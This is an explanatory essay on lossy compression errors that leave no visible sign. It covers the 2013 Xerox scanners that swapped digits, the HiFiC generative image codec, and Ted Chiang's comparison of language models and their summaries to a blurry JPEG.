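# Image codecs that invent detail, scanners that changed digits, and AI summaries that alter their sources

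## Lossy copies, silent errors and the comparison with language models

Lossy compression shrinks a file by discarding some of its information. Nearly every photograph, song and film on the internet has gone through it, and the losses rarely bother anyone. Engineers choose what to discard with human eyes and ears in mind, and a file compressed too far looks or sounds bad. A few lossy systems, however, make errors that readers have no warning of, because the copy still looks clean. In 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel found that certain Xerox scanners were replacing digits in documents with other, perfectly legible digits. More recent image codecs, built on machine learning, add realistic detail that was never in the original picture.

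Text written by AI can also contain errors that look correct, such as a wrong figure in a summary. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that a chatbot's false answers are compression errors like those the scanners made. People now also use AI to summarise news, research papers and meetings, and to edit their own documents.

### Lossless and lossy compression

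A codec is a pair of programs. The encoder turns the source (the original page, image, text or recording) into a smaller file, and the decoder turns that file back into something a person can read, look at or play. If the decoder returns the source bit for bit, the compression is lossless. The zip format is lossless. It finds repetition in a file and stores the repeated part once. People use lossless compression for text and computer programs, where one wrong character can do great damage, but there is a limit to how much space it can save. Chiang gives the example of a one-gigabyte snapshot of Wikipedia used in a long-running compression contest. Zip reduces it to about 300 megabytes, and the best entry as of early 2023 had reduced it to 115.

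Lossy compression can shrink data further because its decoder only has to return an approximation. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of MP3 files, which leave out frequencies that people mostly cannot hear, and JPEGs, which leave out slight variations of colour that the eye hardly picks up. Engineers describe the trade-off in terms of rate, which is how much information the encoder keeps, and distortion, which is the measured difference between the reconstruction and the source.

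The usual measure of rate for images is bits per pixel, the size of the compressed file in bits divided by the number of pixels. An uncompressed photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels uses 24 bits per pixel, eight each for red, green and blue, which comes to 24 million bits, or three megabytes. If a JPEG encoder reduces it to 100 kilobytes, the file has 800,000 bits for a million pixels, or 0.8 bits per pixel, a thirtieth of the original size. At 0.1 bits per pixel, the decoder has one bit for every ten pixels, and most of the image it displays has to come from somewhere other than the file.

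How a decoder fills in detail missing from the file depends on its design. A simple decoder uses something like an average of the surroundings, which looks blurry. The decoder in a generative image codec, such as HiFiC, is trained to produce realistic detail where the file specifies none. It relies on a prior, which is what a system has learned about likely content before it processes a particular source.

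### Visible and silent errors

Suppose someone saves a scan of an invoice for 65.40 as a very small JPEG, and the 6 blurs until it could be a 6 or an 8. The reader can see that the digit is unreliable and checks the paper original. If the decoder draws a sharp 8 instead, the reader has no visible reason to check and pays 85.40.

The smudge is a visible error, while the crisp 8 is a silent one, a change of content that leaves no visible sign in the output. It is specifically a symbol substitution, the replacement of one letter or digit by another legible one. Ordinary measures of distortion do little to catch it, because a 6 and an 8 differ by only a few dark dots on a page of millions. Chiang likewise argues that the problem with the Xerox machines was that the wrong numbers were readable, not that the machines used a lossy format. If the copies had been blurry, everyone would have known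 to distrust them.

### How a language model writes a summary, and how the summary can fail

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Training on trillions of tokens sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. To get a summary, a user supplies the source and an instruction to summarise it. The model computes probabilities for the first token of the summary. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one, until the summary is complete. A figure appears in the summary because it was probable given both the source and the weights set in training. No step copies it from the source the way a computer copies a file. Most of the time the source has the stronger influence and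 the figure is right.

The standard for judging a summary is faithfulness, which means agreement with the source, whether or not the source is true. A summary can be unfaithful in three ways. If a company's report states that sales fell by 3 per cent, excluding Asia, then a summary stating that sales rose by 3 per cent contains a contradicted claim. A summary that attributes the fall to bad weather, which the report never mentions, contains an unsupported addition. (The broader term "unsupported claim" covers both, since a source does not support what it contradicts.) Leaving out the exclusion of Asia is an omission. Every summary leaves things out, so only the loss of something important counts. A checker can find an omission only by reading the source, because the summary contains no sentence to look up.

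Researchers divide these further. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) distinguishes entity errors, which are wrong names, numbers or main subjects, from wrong relations between them, such as a verb that reverses who did what. It separates both from facts and opinions that the source cannot confirm. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for summaries of conversations, lists missed turns, invented turns and the subtler error of reporting a speaker's claim as fact.

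Entity errors are the summary errors most like the scanner's wrong digits, and there is some evidence that they make up a small part of the problem. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) classified the faithfulness errors in summaries of book-length texts. Material from outside the source accounted for 95 per cent of them and misstatements of the source for 5 per cent. A little under half of those misstatements were entity errors, or about one in 45 of all the errors. These figures are shares of the errors, not rates at which errors occur, and summarising a whole book is an extreme case. Still, they are a reason not to assume that AI summaries mostly go wrong by swapping one detail for another.

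### Chiang's essay

Chiang's essay appeared in the *New Yorker* on 9 February 2023, about ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Chiang opens with the Xerox case and then asks the reader to imagine losing the internet for good. You want to keep a copy of all the text on the Web, but your server has room for only one per cent of it. Lossless compression cannot shrink the text that much, so you write a program that finds statistical regularities in the text and stores those. You can then ask questions and get the gist, but you cannot search for an exact quotation because the original words are not stored. Chiang proposes that a large language model is roughly this kind of copy.

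If a program has to rebuild text after discarding 99 per cent of it, much of what it produces will be fabricated, which would explain the false statements that people call hallucinations. Chiang likens the process to interpolation, in which an image program estimates a missing pixel from its neighbours. A model's approximations are harder to notice than blur in a photograph because they are written in the same grammatical prose as the rest of its output. Chiang writes that you have to compare them with the original to identify them, which for a chatbot means the Web or your own knowledge of the world.

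Chiang also separates two kinds of blur. He accepts restating information in different words but not making information up, at least for someone looking for facts. In early 2023, he considered it an open question whether engineers could remove the fabrication and keep the rewording. This is also the central technical question for summaries, because a summary that never reworded anything would just be a set of extracts.

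The essay was widely read, and the programmer Simon Willison recommended it the same day as "a brilliant analogy". The analogy also has some basis in theory. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes, the best possible predictor of some data is also the best possible compressor of it. Conklin and colleagues measured how much the internal states of trained models retain about the input text and about the text to come. During training, the larger models in their study moved towards the theoretical optimum, at which a model keeps only what helps it predict. Across 47 models, those closer to the optimum also tended to score better on standard tests. So the word "compression" is fair, but it does not imply that a model is shallow.

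### Objections to the analogy

Some critics object that a model's memory is not evenly blurred. Chiang's claim that a search for an exact quotation would never succeed was too strong. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books, looking for passages that a model would continue word for word. The test is demanding, because a model that gives each correct token a probability of 90 per cent will get 50 in a row only about once in 200 attempts. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from its opening few words. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) had already amended Chiang's JPEG comparison, saying that some parts are blurrier than others and some are not blurry at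 all. In *The Fallacy of Compression*, the law professor Matthew Sag, writing about copyright, argues that this unevenness makes the comparison "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading". An MP3 encoder discards the same categories of sound from every recording, by rules that engineers set in advance. Nobody can predict which works a language model will retain, so its losses are harder for a reader to allow for when deciding which answers to trust.

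Another objection is that JPEG decoders and chatbots have different purposes. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, points out that a JPEG decoder is meant to recreate one particular picture, whereas a chatbot writing an encyclopaedia article need not recreate the existing one, since many other articles would do as well. The post instead compares training to making orange juice concentrate. Training removes the randomness from human writing as a factory removes the water, and the model adds fresh randomness to produce more writing of the same kind. Yann Le Du, in Better Programming's *ChatGPT is not just lossy compression*, agrees that models do not aim to preserve every detail. He adds that Chiang's two machines do not even resemble each other, because the Xerox format looks for matching shapes on the page and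 JPEG does not. These objections hold for chatbots in general but are much weaker for summaries. A summary has one source, whose particulars it ought to preserve, so a sum of money that differs from the source is an error however good the sentence around it.

Domenic Denicola, a software engineer, rejects the analogy as "wrong and misleading" and offers a replacement, which Denicola credits to the pseudonymous writer Janus. On this account, a language model is a simulator, and ChatGPT is one of the characters it can simulate, a bland and wordy assistant. Unlike the JPEG analogy, this explains why the same model may fail a word problem as the assistant but solve it when a user asks it to play an algebra teacher. Denicola objects to the idea that these systems are "just" predicting text, and the simulator analogy may well be the better guide to what they can do. Chiang's observation about errors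 still holds, however, because a simulated assistant can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one.

The computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho defends the comparison in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other*. JPEG and language-model training both replace a complicated distribution (all natural images, all human text) with a simpler one that only approximates it. Where the two differ, the simpler one makes things likely that were never in the original. This causes defects in pictures and hallucinations in language models, but it also lets a language model write a good sentence that nobody has written before, which is why the fault is hard to remove.

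Chiang's evidence about what language models can do has held up worst. The essay noted that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, could add two-digit numbers but got only a tenth of five-digit sums right, and took this as a sign that such models learn the surface of arithmetic but not its principles. In June 2026, *Copium Copitatus Omnia Copium*, in the newsletter AGI Friday, contrasted that passage with an AI system's disproof of an eighty-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Chiang also predicted that developers would keep machine-written text out of their training data, just as nobody makes photocopies of photocopies, and conceded that the analogy would no longer apply once models produced output as good as their input. The philosopher Henry Shevlin points out in *Contra Chiang on machine consciousness* (2026) that developers now routinely train on such text, which improves the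 models when done carefully. By Chiang's own test, then, the analogy no longer holds as a general account of language models, though the narrower claim that their errors show no visible sign does not depend on it.

### Answering from memory and summarising a source

Chiang's chatbot answers from what training left in its weights, whereas a summariser has the full source available as it writes. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested these two skills separately. One set of questions required facts from memory. Another supplied a document with an instruction to use nothing else, and responses were graded on whether they kept to the document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57 per cent from memory and 36 per cent with a document, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31 and 62 per cent. The two sets differ in difficulty, so a model's two scores are not directly comparable,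 but the models' ranking reversed between the sets. How often chatbots misremember the Web is therefore a poor guide to how often they misreport a page they have been given.

Having the source also lets a reader check a summary line by line, as Kriesel could check a scan against the paper, but nobody can check a chatbot's answer against all of its training text. Chiang closed by asking what use a blurry JPEG is to someone who still has the original, and Le Du replied that people who own a book still find a summary of it useful. They do, mainly because it saves them from reading the book, so readers will often skip the comparison even though they can always make it. The remaining questions are whether AI summaries and AI-edited documents replace correct details with plausible wrong ones, as the scanners did with digits, and if so, how often and whether the cause is the same.

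## The Xerox scanners that changed digits

Kriesel reports in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that he and others discovered the problem on 24 July 2013, when they scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre, an office machine that prints, copies and scans, and then printed the file. Each room on the plan had a small box with its area in square metres. On the printout, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres, while the much larger room next to it was labelled as 14. The figures were sharp and sat neatly in their boxes.

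Three of the labels were wrong. According to The Independent, one room's label had changed from 14.13 to 17.42 square metres and another's from 21.11 to 14.13. The second room's new figure was the first room's correct area, which suggests that the machine had reused a whole label from elsewhere on the page. Of the two models Kriesel tried, the WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors every time, while the WorkCentre 7556 made different ones on each of three runs. Scanning the plan twice and comparing the copies would therefore have revealed the errors on the 7556 but not on the 7535.

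Many scanners also run optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the picture of a page into searchable text and often misreads characters. Kriesel had switched OCR off and the file was a plain image, so the machine had changed the picture itself.

The second example was a table of costs that the 7535 had scanned some weeks earlier. A 65 had become an 85, and somebody noticed only because the figures in such tables normally run in ascending order. After Kriesel published the table as an example of the fault, readers pointed out that a 60 had also become an 80, which he had missed.

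Kriesel then printed a test page of numbers in 7-point Arial and scanned it on the 7535. He ran text recognition on the scan afterwards, solely so that a computer could compare it with the original, and checked the mismatches by hand because recognition software also makes mistakes. Many sixes had become eights, often with correct sixes all around them. The false eights had the small dent on the left side that an 8 has and a 6 lacks, so they were complete eights, not sixes closed up by stray dots. He put an error-free copy of the page online so that owners of other machines could run the same test.

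### How a 6 becomes an 8

The scanners saved these pages in JBIG2, an international standard for black-and-white images. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Lossy/lossless coding of bi-level images* (2019) allows both lossless and lossy coding and includes dictionaries of repeated symbols. Such dictionaries work well for text because a page of several thousand characters may contain only a few dozen different shapes.

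Kriesel could not see Xerox's code, so he based his explanation of the fault on how such encoders usually work. The encoder cuts the page into small images, typically one for each letter or digit, and groups those that look alike. It stores one image from each group, and for the others it records only which stored image to draw and where. The decoder then rebuilds the page by drawing the stored images in their recorded positions.

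Everything depends on how alike two shapes must be to count as the same. Most encoders have a setting for this, as PDF Tools' *Is JBIG2 soon banned?* explains, and a setting that is too loose lets an encoder file a 6 under the symbol for 8. An invented example shows how. Here are an 8 and a 6 on a grid of five by seven pixels, with the pixels that differ marked on the right:

```
the 8     the 6     difference
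.###.     .###.     .....
#...#     #....     ....x
#...#     #....     ....x
.###.     ####.     x....
#...#     #...#     .....
#...#     #...#     .....
.###.     .###.     .....
```

Suppose the encoder has already stored the 8 when it reaches the 6. It counts three differing pixels out of 35. If the limit is four, the encoder treats the 6 as another copy of the 8 and stores only "symbol 1, at this position". The decoder then draws a perfect 8 where the 6 was. If the 6 had come first on the page, the 8 would have been replaced by a 6.

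A limit of zero would prevent this but would save almost no space, because two prints of the same digit hardly ever scan identically. A limit of two allows for small differences and still keeps the clean 6 and the clean 8 apart. But if a 6 has a speck of dirt at the right-hand end of its second row, where the 8 has ink, it differs from the stored 8 by only two pixels. An encoder that accepts the first match within the limit will draw that 6 as an 8, while the clean sixes around it come out correctly. Kriesel's test page also had some sixes right and others wrong, but we can't conclude from this toy example that Xerox's encoder failed in exactly this way.

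Real scans have more pixels, but not always many more. A digit in 7-point Arial is about 21 pixels tall at a resolution of 300 dots per inch (dpi), and about 14 pixels tall at 200 dpi. The stroke that separates an 8 from a 6 is then only a few pixels long.

The method in the example, called pattern matching and substitution, is lossy. Once the encoder has replaced the 6, the file contains no trace of it. A related method, soft pattern matching, starts the same way but also stores a difference image, which in the example would be the three marked pixels. The decoder draws the 8, flips those three pixels and recovers the 6. A bad match then makes the file a little larger but cannot change a digit. Kriesel concluded that Xerox had left out this correction step.

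He also insisted that JBIG2 was not at fault. The standard specifies how a decoder must interpret a file, but it lets the encoder's programmer choose how to look for matching shapes, how strict to be and whether to store the differences. A PDF reader that displayed a false 8 was decoding the file correctly, because the error was already in it.

The encoder replaced a 6 with an 8 from elsewhere on the page because the two looked similar and the 8 was already in its dictionary. It compared only the shapes of the digits, not their meaning, and had no prior about which prices or room sizes are likely.

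### The dispute with Xerox

Kriesel reported the fault on 25 July. For the next week he dealt with Xerox's support staff by phone and in person, and none of them knew that the machines could substitute characters. Helpdesk staff tried the test on their own devices and got the same errors. Still without a solution, he published his findings on 1 August. Kriesel reports in *Xerox scanning errors reproduced* that Xerox's German office then phoned to say it had at first thought he was joking. By 2 August readers around the world were reproducing the fault, and some had written to tell him that JBIG2 compression could be the cause.

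On the morning of 6 August, a reader told Kriesel about a notice in the copier's settings. The machines offered three quality levels, "normal", "higher" and "highest". Next to the setting, Xerox warned that with "normal", "character substitution errors may occur with some originals". The user guides contained similar warnings. Switching to "higher" stopped the errors on the reader's machine.

That afternoon Kriesel spoke to Rick Dastin, a vice-president of Xerox, and Francis Tse, an engineer there. By his account in *Conference call with Xerox*, they confirmed that "normal" used JBIG2 and was designed to sacrifice data integrity for smaller files. They told him the other two levels used a different kind of compression and were safe. "Normal" was not the factory setting, so someone at the company with the floor plan must have selected it. All three agreed that the name "normal" might mislead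 people. When Kriesel remarked that Xerox could not prove him wrong if he called a JBIG2 document incorrect, Tse agreed and called it a matter of probability. Kriesel wrote this exchange down from memory. Nobody on the call could explain why the support staff had not known.

Xerox published its first statement while they were talking. In it, Tse advised customers to use the factory settings, with quality at "higher", and wrote that the company did not "normally" see substitutions there. A day later, Dastin wrote in *Update on Scanning Issue*, without that qualification, that customers "will not see a character substitution issue" at factory settings. He added that a coming software patch would disable the strongest compression for everyone else. A company spokesperson told TechNewsWorld, in *Xerox Copiers Found to Futz With the Numbers in Scanned Docs*, that the problem affected a few users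 who had changed their settings. Kriesel told the same reporter that he agreed with Xerox that this was not really a bug, but called it a failure of communication with the same consequences as one.

Dastin defended the design when a reader of the Xerox blog quoted the user guide to him. He replied that Xerox had known substitution was possible and had told customers so. He said very small files were useful for storing large numbers of low-quality images for quick reference, or for sending scans over slow connections, and that the company expected people with important numeric documents to choose a better setting. This is a reasonable defence of offering the mode but a weak defence of the warning, which an administrator might see when changing the setting but a colleague who later opened the PDF would not. Kriesel argued that Xerox should either remove the mode or watermark every file and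 make users dismiss a warning at every scan.

The dispute soon turned to the settings that Xerox had called safe. On 8 August another commenter on the Xerox blog reported tests on two models, the WorkCentre 7655 and 5665, in which digits changed at the factory settings and, less often, even at the highest quality. Xerox looked at the images and replied that it was confident they did not show character substitution. On 9 August Kriesel also found changed digits on a WorkCentre 7545 in Bonn, using the "higher" quality setting at 300 dpi, above Xerox's recommended minimum of 200 dpi. This time he waited to publish until Xerox had seen the errors on its own 7545 in the United States.

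Two days later Kriesel tested the last remaining level, as he describes in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*. He scanned at all three levels and compared the file sizes to check that the menu was really changing the compression. The files were 21, 34 and 67 kilobytes, so the setting worked, but all three contained wrong numbers. In every test, a single page had been enough to produce errors. He sent Xerox the files and gave it three hours before publishing, because he thought a longer silence might be dangerous.

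On the evening of 11 August, Dastin conceded for Xerox that the default and highest settings made substitution much less likely but, "due to a software bug", did not rule it out. He and Tse also phoned Kriesel to say that they had found the bug. In *Xerox scanning issue fully confirmed, indeed software bug*, Kriesel wrote that he was relieved not to be remembered as someone who had failed to read the manual. He dates the bug to about 2005, eight years earlier.

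The scanners therefore had two faults. In "normal" mode, Xerox had knowingly accepted that characters might change and had put a warning in the settings. In the other two modes, a programming error also changed characters without Xerox's knowledge, so the company had been recommending unsafe settings as the remedy. Kriesel had passed this advice on to his readers.

In a list of questions and answers dated 13 August, Xerox (2013) called substitution "unlikely" in normal office documents scanned at factory settings. It contrasted these with "stress documents", which combine small type with poor legibility and stray specks, or have already been scanned several times. Most of the errors probably did occur in stress documents. But floor plans and cost tables are normal office documents to the people who work with them, and they often contain small digits that matter. Kriesel maintained that the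 scanners had also changed small characters that were perfectly readable on paper.

Xerox then asked Kriesel to try the patch on his own test pages. In *Xerox patch pretested*, he reports that it removed pattern matching from all three modes and that he could no longer find a changed number, though before the patch he could find one within seconds on any test page. The files were slightly larger. Repeated digits now differed slightly from one another, as they should when the encoder no longer reuses one shape for all of them. A low-resolution scan at the strongest compression still looked bad, he wrote, but the ugly digits at least came from the right place on the paper.

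Xerox released the first patches on 22 August for four groups of machines, including the WorkCentre 75xx series. The Register (2013) reported that the company hoped to supply the rest in the week of 26 August. Xerox's *LL-Patch Update* (2013) explained that patched machines would no longer offer extremely small files. Owners could check for the patch by looking for the letters LL at the end of the network software's version number.

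### What the patch could not repair

The patch changed only future scans. A file made with pattern matching and substitution contains only the substitute, not the shape it replaced, so no program can work out afterwards which digits were wrong. To check them, the owner needs the paper original or another independent record. Xerox said the fault did not affect ordinary photocopies or traditional faxes, which the machines processed differently, or scans saved as TIFF files. It did affect scans to PDF, which offices often make to keep a document for years.

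Nobody knew where all the machines were, because Xerox sold through a decentralised network and had no complete list of customers. It relied on its blog and the press to reach them. Dastin told Kriesel that there might be hundreds of thousands of the machines, and *Traue keinem Scan* (Köchling, 2021), an article for German tax advisers, gives an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000. In January 2014 Xerox told a worried reader in Australia that it had resolved the issue months earlier by distributing patches worldwide. But Kriesel suspected that hundreds of thousands of devices were still running the old software, since an owner who had missed the news had no reason to look for an update. Neither Xerox nor Kriesel gave a count of patched machines.

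Kriesel also argued that the affected scans, even those without errors, had lost all value as legal evidence because nobody could prove what had been on the paper. He called this an amateur's assessment, and it probably goes too far, since a bank statement or the other party's copy of a contract can still confirm a figure. But his argument is hard to rebut when the dispute is about one digit and only the scan remains. In Germany, a stored scan must visually match the paper original. Köchling explains that if a tax auditor finds years later that a business's scanned records are unreliable, the auditor may have to reject the accounts and estimate the tax.

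Companies that wrote to Kriesel for help wanted to correct their archives and avoid publicity. They also wanted to keep their right to compensation, so they had to make the corrections without destroying evidence.

### Rules for scans that replace paper

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) restricted the technique in response to the case. Its guideline on "replacement scanning", in which an organisation scans a document and then destroys the paper, prohibited pattern matching and substitution from 16 March 2015, as well as soft pattern matching. Johnson (2015), in *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content*, quotes the original wording, which did not name JBIG2. The rule bound federal agencies, and Johnson adds that a Swiss body responsible for electronic records had recently adopted a similar one.

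In the March 2017 version, BSI replaced the names of the two methods with a broader term, "symbol coding", which a footnote explains by reference to the JBIG2 standard. Scanning systems must not use symbol coding, although both lossless and lossy compression are acceptable in principle. BSI says that imprecise or faulty symbol coding can change a document's meaning, for instance by swapping characters. It adds that even a correct implementation cannot provide the necessary legal certainty, because nobody can reliably establish that the scan matches the original in appearance and content.

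BSI's rule prohibits pattern matching, not the JBIG2 file format, though people often describe it as a ban on JBIG2, as Kriesel does in his timeline. Johnson took JBIG2 without pattern matching to be unaffected, whereas PDF Tools, a software company, concluded that the rule excluded even lossless JBIG2. Johnson's reading fits the wording better. In one respect, BSI went further than the Xerox fault required, by also excluding soft pattern matching with stored differences, which Kriesel says loses nothing. Ordinary lossy compression, which blurs the image, remains acceptable.

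The ban was still in force in August 2021, when Köchling quoted it and credited Kriesel with the change. According to BSI, the current edition of the guideline is version 1.5, from December 2024. Anyone choosing scanning software now should check the compression rule in that edition, because BSI has reworded it before.

*Verfahren des Scannens in der elektronischen Aktenführung* (2024), a leaflet from the German Federal Archives (Bundesarchiv), treats the BSI guideline as the state of the art that the law requires of federal agencies. The guideline matters because agencies may destroy the paper original after checking the scan. They usually keep it for a few days or weeks for this purpose, and with large volumes they may check only a sample. BSI's 2017 version lists missing pages, poor legibility and damaged files as examples of what the checks should find. A substituted digit is none of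 these, so excluding the technique in advance is safer than relying on inspection.

### What is known about actual harm

Kriesel warned that changed digits could lead to wrong invoices, unsafe bridges and wrong doses of medicine, though he had found no such cases. The two working documents he published, the floor plan and the cost table, contained real errors, but he describes no damage from either. Neither he nor Xerox reported an injury, a structural failure or a financial loss caused by a changed digit.

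There is better evidence that important documents were exposed to the fault. A commenter on Xerox's blog, who supported about 500 of the company's copiers for a large Canadian city, wrote that the department approving building designs used the machines to keep its records. Köchling mentions German state archives and the US military among the users. Kriesel writes that several well-known companies contacted him, including some that were already certain they had a serious problem and some in security-critical fields. He promised them anonymity, so outsiders cannot check what they found.

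Nobody has established how many documents the machines altered. Kriesel found errors on every page he tested, but he had chosen small type to provoke them. Xerox said most customers would never encounter the problem but gave no measured rate. The lack of confirmed harm is also weak evidence that errors were rare, because the machines gave no warning of them. People noticed the errors in the floor plan and the cost table only because the numbers looked implausible next to those around them. Someone who lost money through a wrong digit elsewhere would probably blame a typing error.

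## HiFiC, an image codec trained to look realistic

*High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression* (2020), a Google Research paper by Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues, describes HiFiC, short for High Fidelity Compression. HiFiC made generative compression convincing for ordinary photographs. Engineers who build generative codecs want their decoders to add content, because the alternative at very small file sizes is blur. Xerox never wanted its scanners to add content to a page, though it accepted that risk in one mode.

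HiFiC's direct predecessor, described in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Extreme Learned Image Compression* (Agustsson, Tschannen and colleagues, 2018), was a codec that "synthesizes details it cannot afford to store". It worked below 0.1 bits per pixel, and viewers preferred it to BPG, a leading hand-designed codec, even when BPG used about twice as many bits. But its pictures often kept only the general content of the source. HiFiC's files were somewhat larger, at roughly 0.12 to 0.36 bits per pixel, and its pictures stayed much closer to the original. *StableCodec* (2025), a paper on a later codec, credits HiFiC with introducing the concept of generative image compression, although the 2018 paper already used the term "generative compression".

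### From image to file and back

HiFiC is a set of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable weights. Its encoder halves the width and height of the image four times and computes 220 numbers for each position in the resulting grid. A photograph of 768 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 48 by 32 positions, one for each block of 16 by 16 pixels.

The codec then rounds these numbers to whole numbers, which form the code, y. Rounding discards information: if the encoder computes 2.3 for one picture and 1.8 for another, the decoder receives 2 for both. Rounding also interferes with training, which makes tiny changes to the weights according to their effect on the result. A tiny change to 2.3 has no effect, because the number still rounds to 2. Mentzer and colleagues therefore round the numbers that go to the decoder but ignore the rounding when they calculate how to adjust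 the weights.

The size of the file depends on a probability model, which assigns a probability to every possible value of each number in the code. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, then uses short bit strings for likely values and long ones for unlikely values. A value with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a value with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. To improve the predictions, the encoder also stores a small amount of side information about the code, which the decoder reads first. Arithmetic coding is lossless, so a poor prediction makes the file larger but doesn't change the numbers.

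At its lowest setting, HiFiC averaged 0.12 bits per pixel in the main test, or about 31 bits for a block of 256 pixels, compared with 6,144 bits uncompressed. Those bits have to cover all 220 numbers, which leaves about a seventh of a bit for each, so the model must be able to predict most of the numbers almost perfectly.

The decoder, which Mentzer and colleagues call the generator, turns the code back into a full-size image. It has no random input, so the same file always gives the same picture. Any detail in a block of lawn that the 31 bits don't specify has to come from the generator's weights, which were set by training on a large collection of photographs from the internet. These weights are HiFiC's prior, and they determine what grass usually looks like in its pictures.

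The last part, the discriminator, is needed only during training. It takes an image and an enlarged copy of the code, and computes the probability that the image is the real photograph rather than a reconstruction. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate photographs from reconstructions more accurately and adjusting the rest of the codec so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Researchers call this arrangement a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

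Giving the discriminator the code makes its test stricter. Mentzer and colleagues point out that without the code, the generator could in principle pass with a natural-looking picture unrelated to the source. The images were also less sharp when they left the code out. Even with the code, the discriminator never compares a reconstruction with its source. It can detect a mismatch between the reconstruction and the code, but the code doesn't contain the details that the encoder discarded, so invented grass can pass if it looks real and fits the code.

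### The training loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. If x is the source image and x′ the reconstruction, HiFiC has these two losses, each averaged over the training images:

```
encoder, probability model and generator:
  λ · r(y)  +  k_M · MSE(x, x′)  +  k_P · LPIPS(x, x′)  −  β · log D(x′, y)

discriminator:
  − log(1 − D(x′, y))  −  log D(x, y)
```

The term r(y) is the number of bits in the code, so the first part of the loss is lower for smaller files. The weight λ sets how much each bit adds to the loss. To keep the average file near a target size, Mentzer and colleagues switch between two values of λ. For a target of 0.14 bits per pixel, λ is 2 when the file is over the target and one sixteenth when it is under.

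MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between each pixel in the source and the same pixel in the reconstruction. This term rewards closeness to the source, but at low bit rates it also causes blur. *Multi-Realism Image Compression with a Conditional Generator* (Agustsson, Minnen and colleagues, 2022) explains that when the file is small, many different images share the same code, and the reconstruction with the lowest expected squared error is their average. If the images all show lawns with the blades of grass in different places, the average is a smooth green patch.

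LPIPS also compares the reconstruction with the source. It runs both through a neural network built to classify images and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. Researchers have adjusted it to match human judgements of how similar two distorted patches look, so it penalizes small shifts in texture less than squared error does.

The last term, −β log D(x′, y), lets the decoder invent texture. D(x′, y) is the discriminator's probability that the reconstruction is a real photograph. With HiFiC's β of 0.15 and natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.10 if that probability is one half and 0.69 if it is one in a hundred. A smooth green patch gets a large penalty because real lawns are never perfectly smooth. Sharp grass with every blade in the wrong place gets a small penalty, although its squared error is higher than the smooth patch's. In a similar example from the 2018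 paper, the encoder has no bits for a tree's texture, so the decoder makes it up. An ordinary codec would display a blurry green blob there.

No term in the loss depends on what a detail means. The two comparisons with the source keep large shapes and colours in place, because errors in those raise the loss a lot. A small detail takes bits to store, and getting it wrong raises the loss from either comparison only slightly. The discriminator's term is as low for a realistic substitute as for the original detail.

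Mentzer and colleagues also trained a version without the discriminator, with the same design and other loss terms. Adding the discriminator improved every measure of realism they used, but made both squared error and LPIPS worse. Increasing β had the same two effects, though they were weaker at higher bit rates. They still needed the comparisons with the source, because training collapsed when they trained the encoder and generator together on the discriminator's term alone.

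### What viewers preferred

Mentzer and colleagues tested HiFiC by asking 14 participants to compare nine versions of each of 20 photographs, chosen at random from a public test set. The versions were made with different codecs and settings. For each photograph, the participant picked a section of 768 by 768 pixels that was not flat or featureless. The original stayed on the right of the screen while the participant switched the left side between two reconstructions and chose the one that looked closer to the original. Each participant spent about an hour on the task, and together they made 4,876 comparisons. The researchers turned these into a ranking with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players.

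| Rank | Codec | Average bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HiFiC, high setting | 0.359 |
| 2 | HiFiC, medium setting | 0.237 |
| 3 | BPG | 0.504 |
| 4 | Mean & Scale Hyperprior | 0.405 |
| 5 | HiFiC, low setting | 0.120 |
| 6 | BPG | 0.390 |
| 7 | Mean & Scale Hyperprior | 0.272 |
| 8 | HiFiC without the discriminator | 0.118 |
| 9 | Mean & Scale Hyperprior | 0.133 |

Mean & Scale Hyperprior is a learned codec with the same kind of probability model as HiFiC, but it is trained to minimise only file size and squared error. The best-known result, in the second and third rows, is that participants preferred HiFiC at 0.237 bits per pixel to BPG at 0.504, which is 2.1 times as many bits. The fourth, fifth and sixth places were almost tied, so HiFiC's low setting did about as well as BPG did with more than three times as many bits. The discriminator accounts for much of HiFiC's advantage, since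 the version without it came eighth with files nearly the same size as the low setting's.

Participants saw the original and were asked to choose the picture closer to it, not the prettier one, which makes the result stronger than a test of appearance alone. But they weren't asked to check particular details, so the study measured overall resemblance and could easily have missed a small change of content. The study was also small, and HiFiC's advantage was uneven. Its medium setting ranked above the larger BPG files for 14 of the 20 photographs.

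The benefit of adversarial training also seems to depend on file size. *Fidelity-preserving Learning-Based Image Compression* (2024) reports a test of a different pair of codecs, one trained with an adversarial term and one without, with 20 participants at five bit rates. At the higher rates, participants saw little difference between the two. The paper concludes that the term brings no advantage there and "may even be detrimental".

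HiFiC is still a standard point of comparison. *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026) includes it in a large blind study alongside much newer codecs.

### Small text, small faces and a warning

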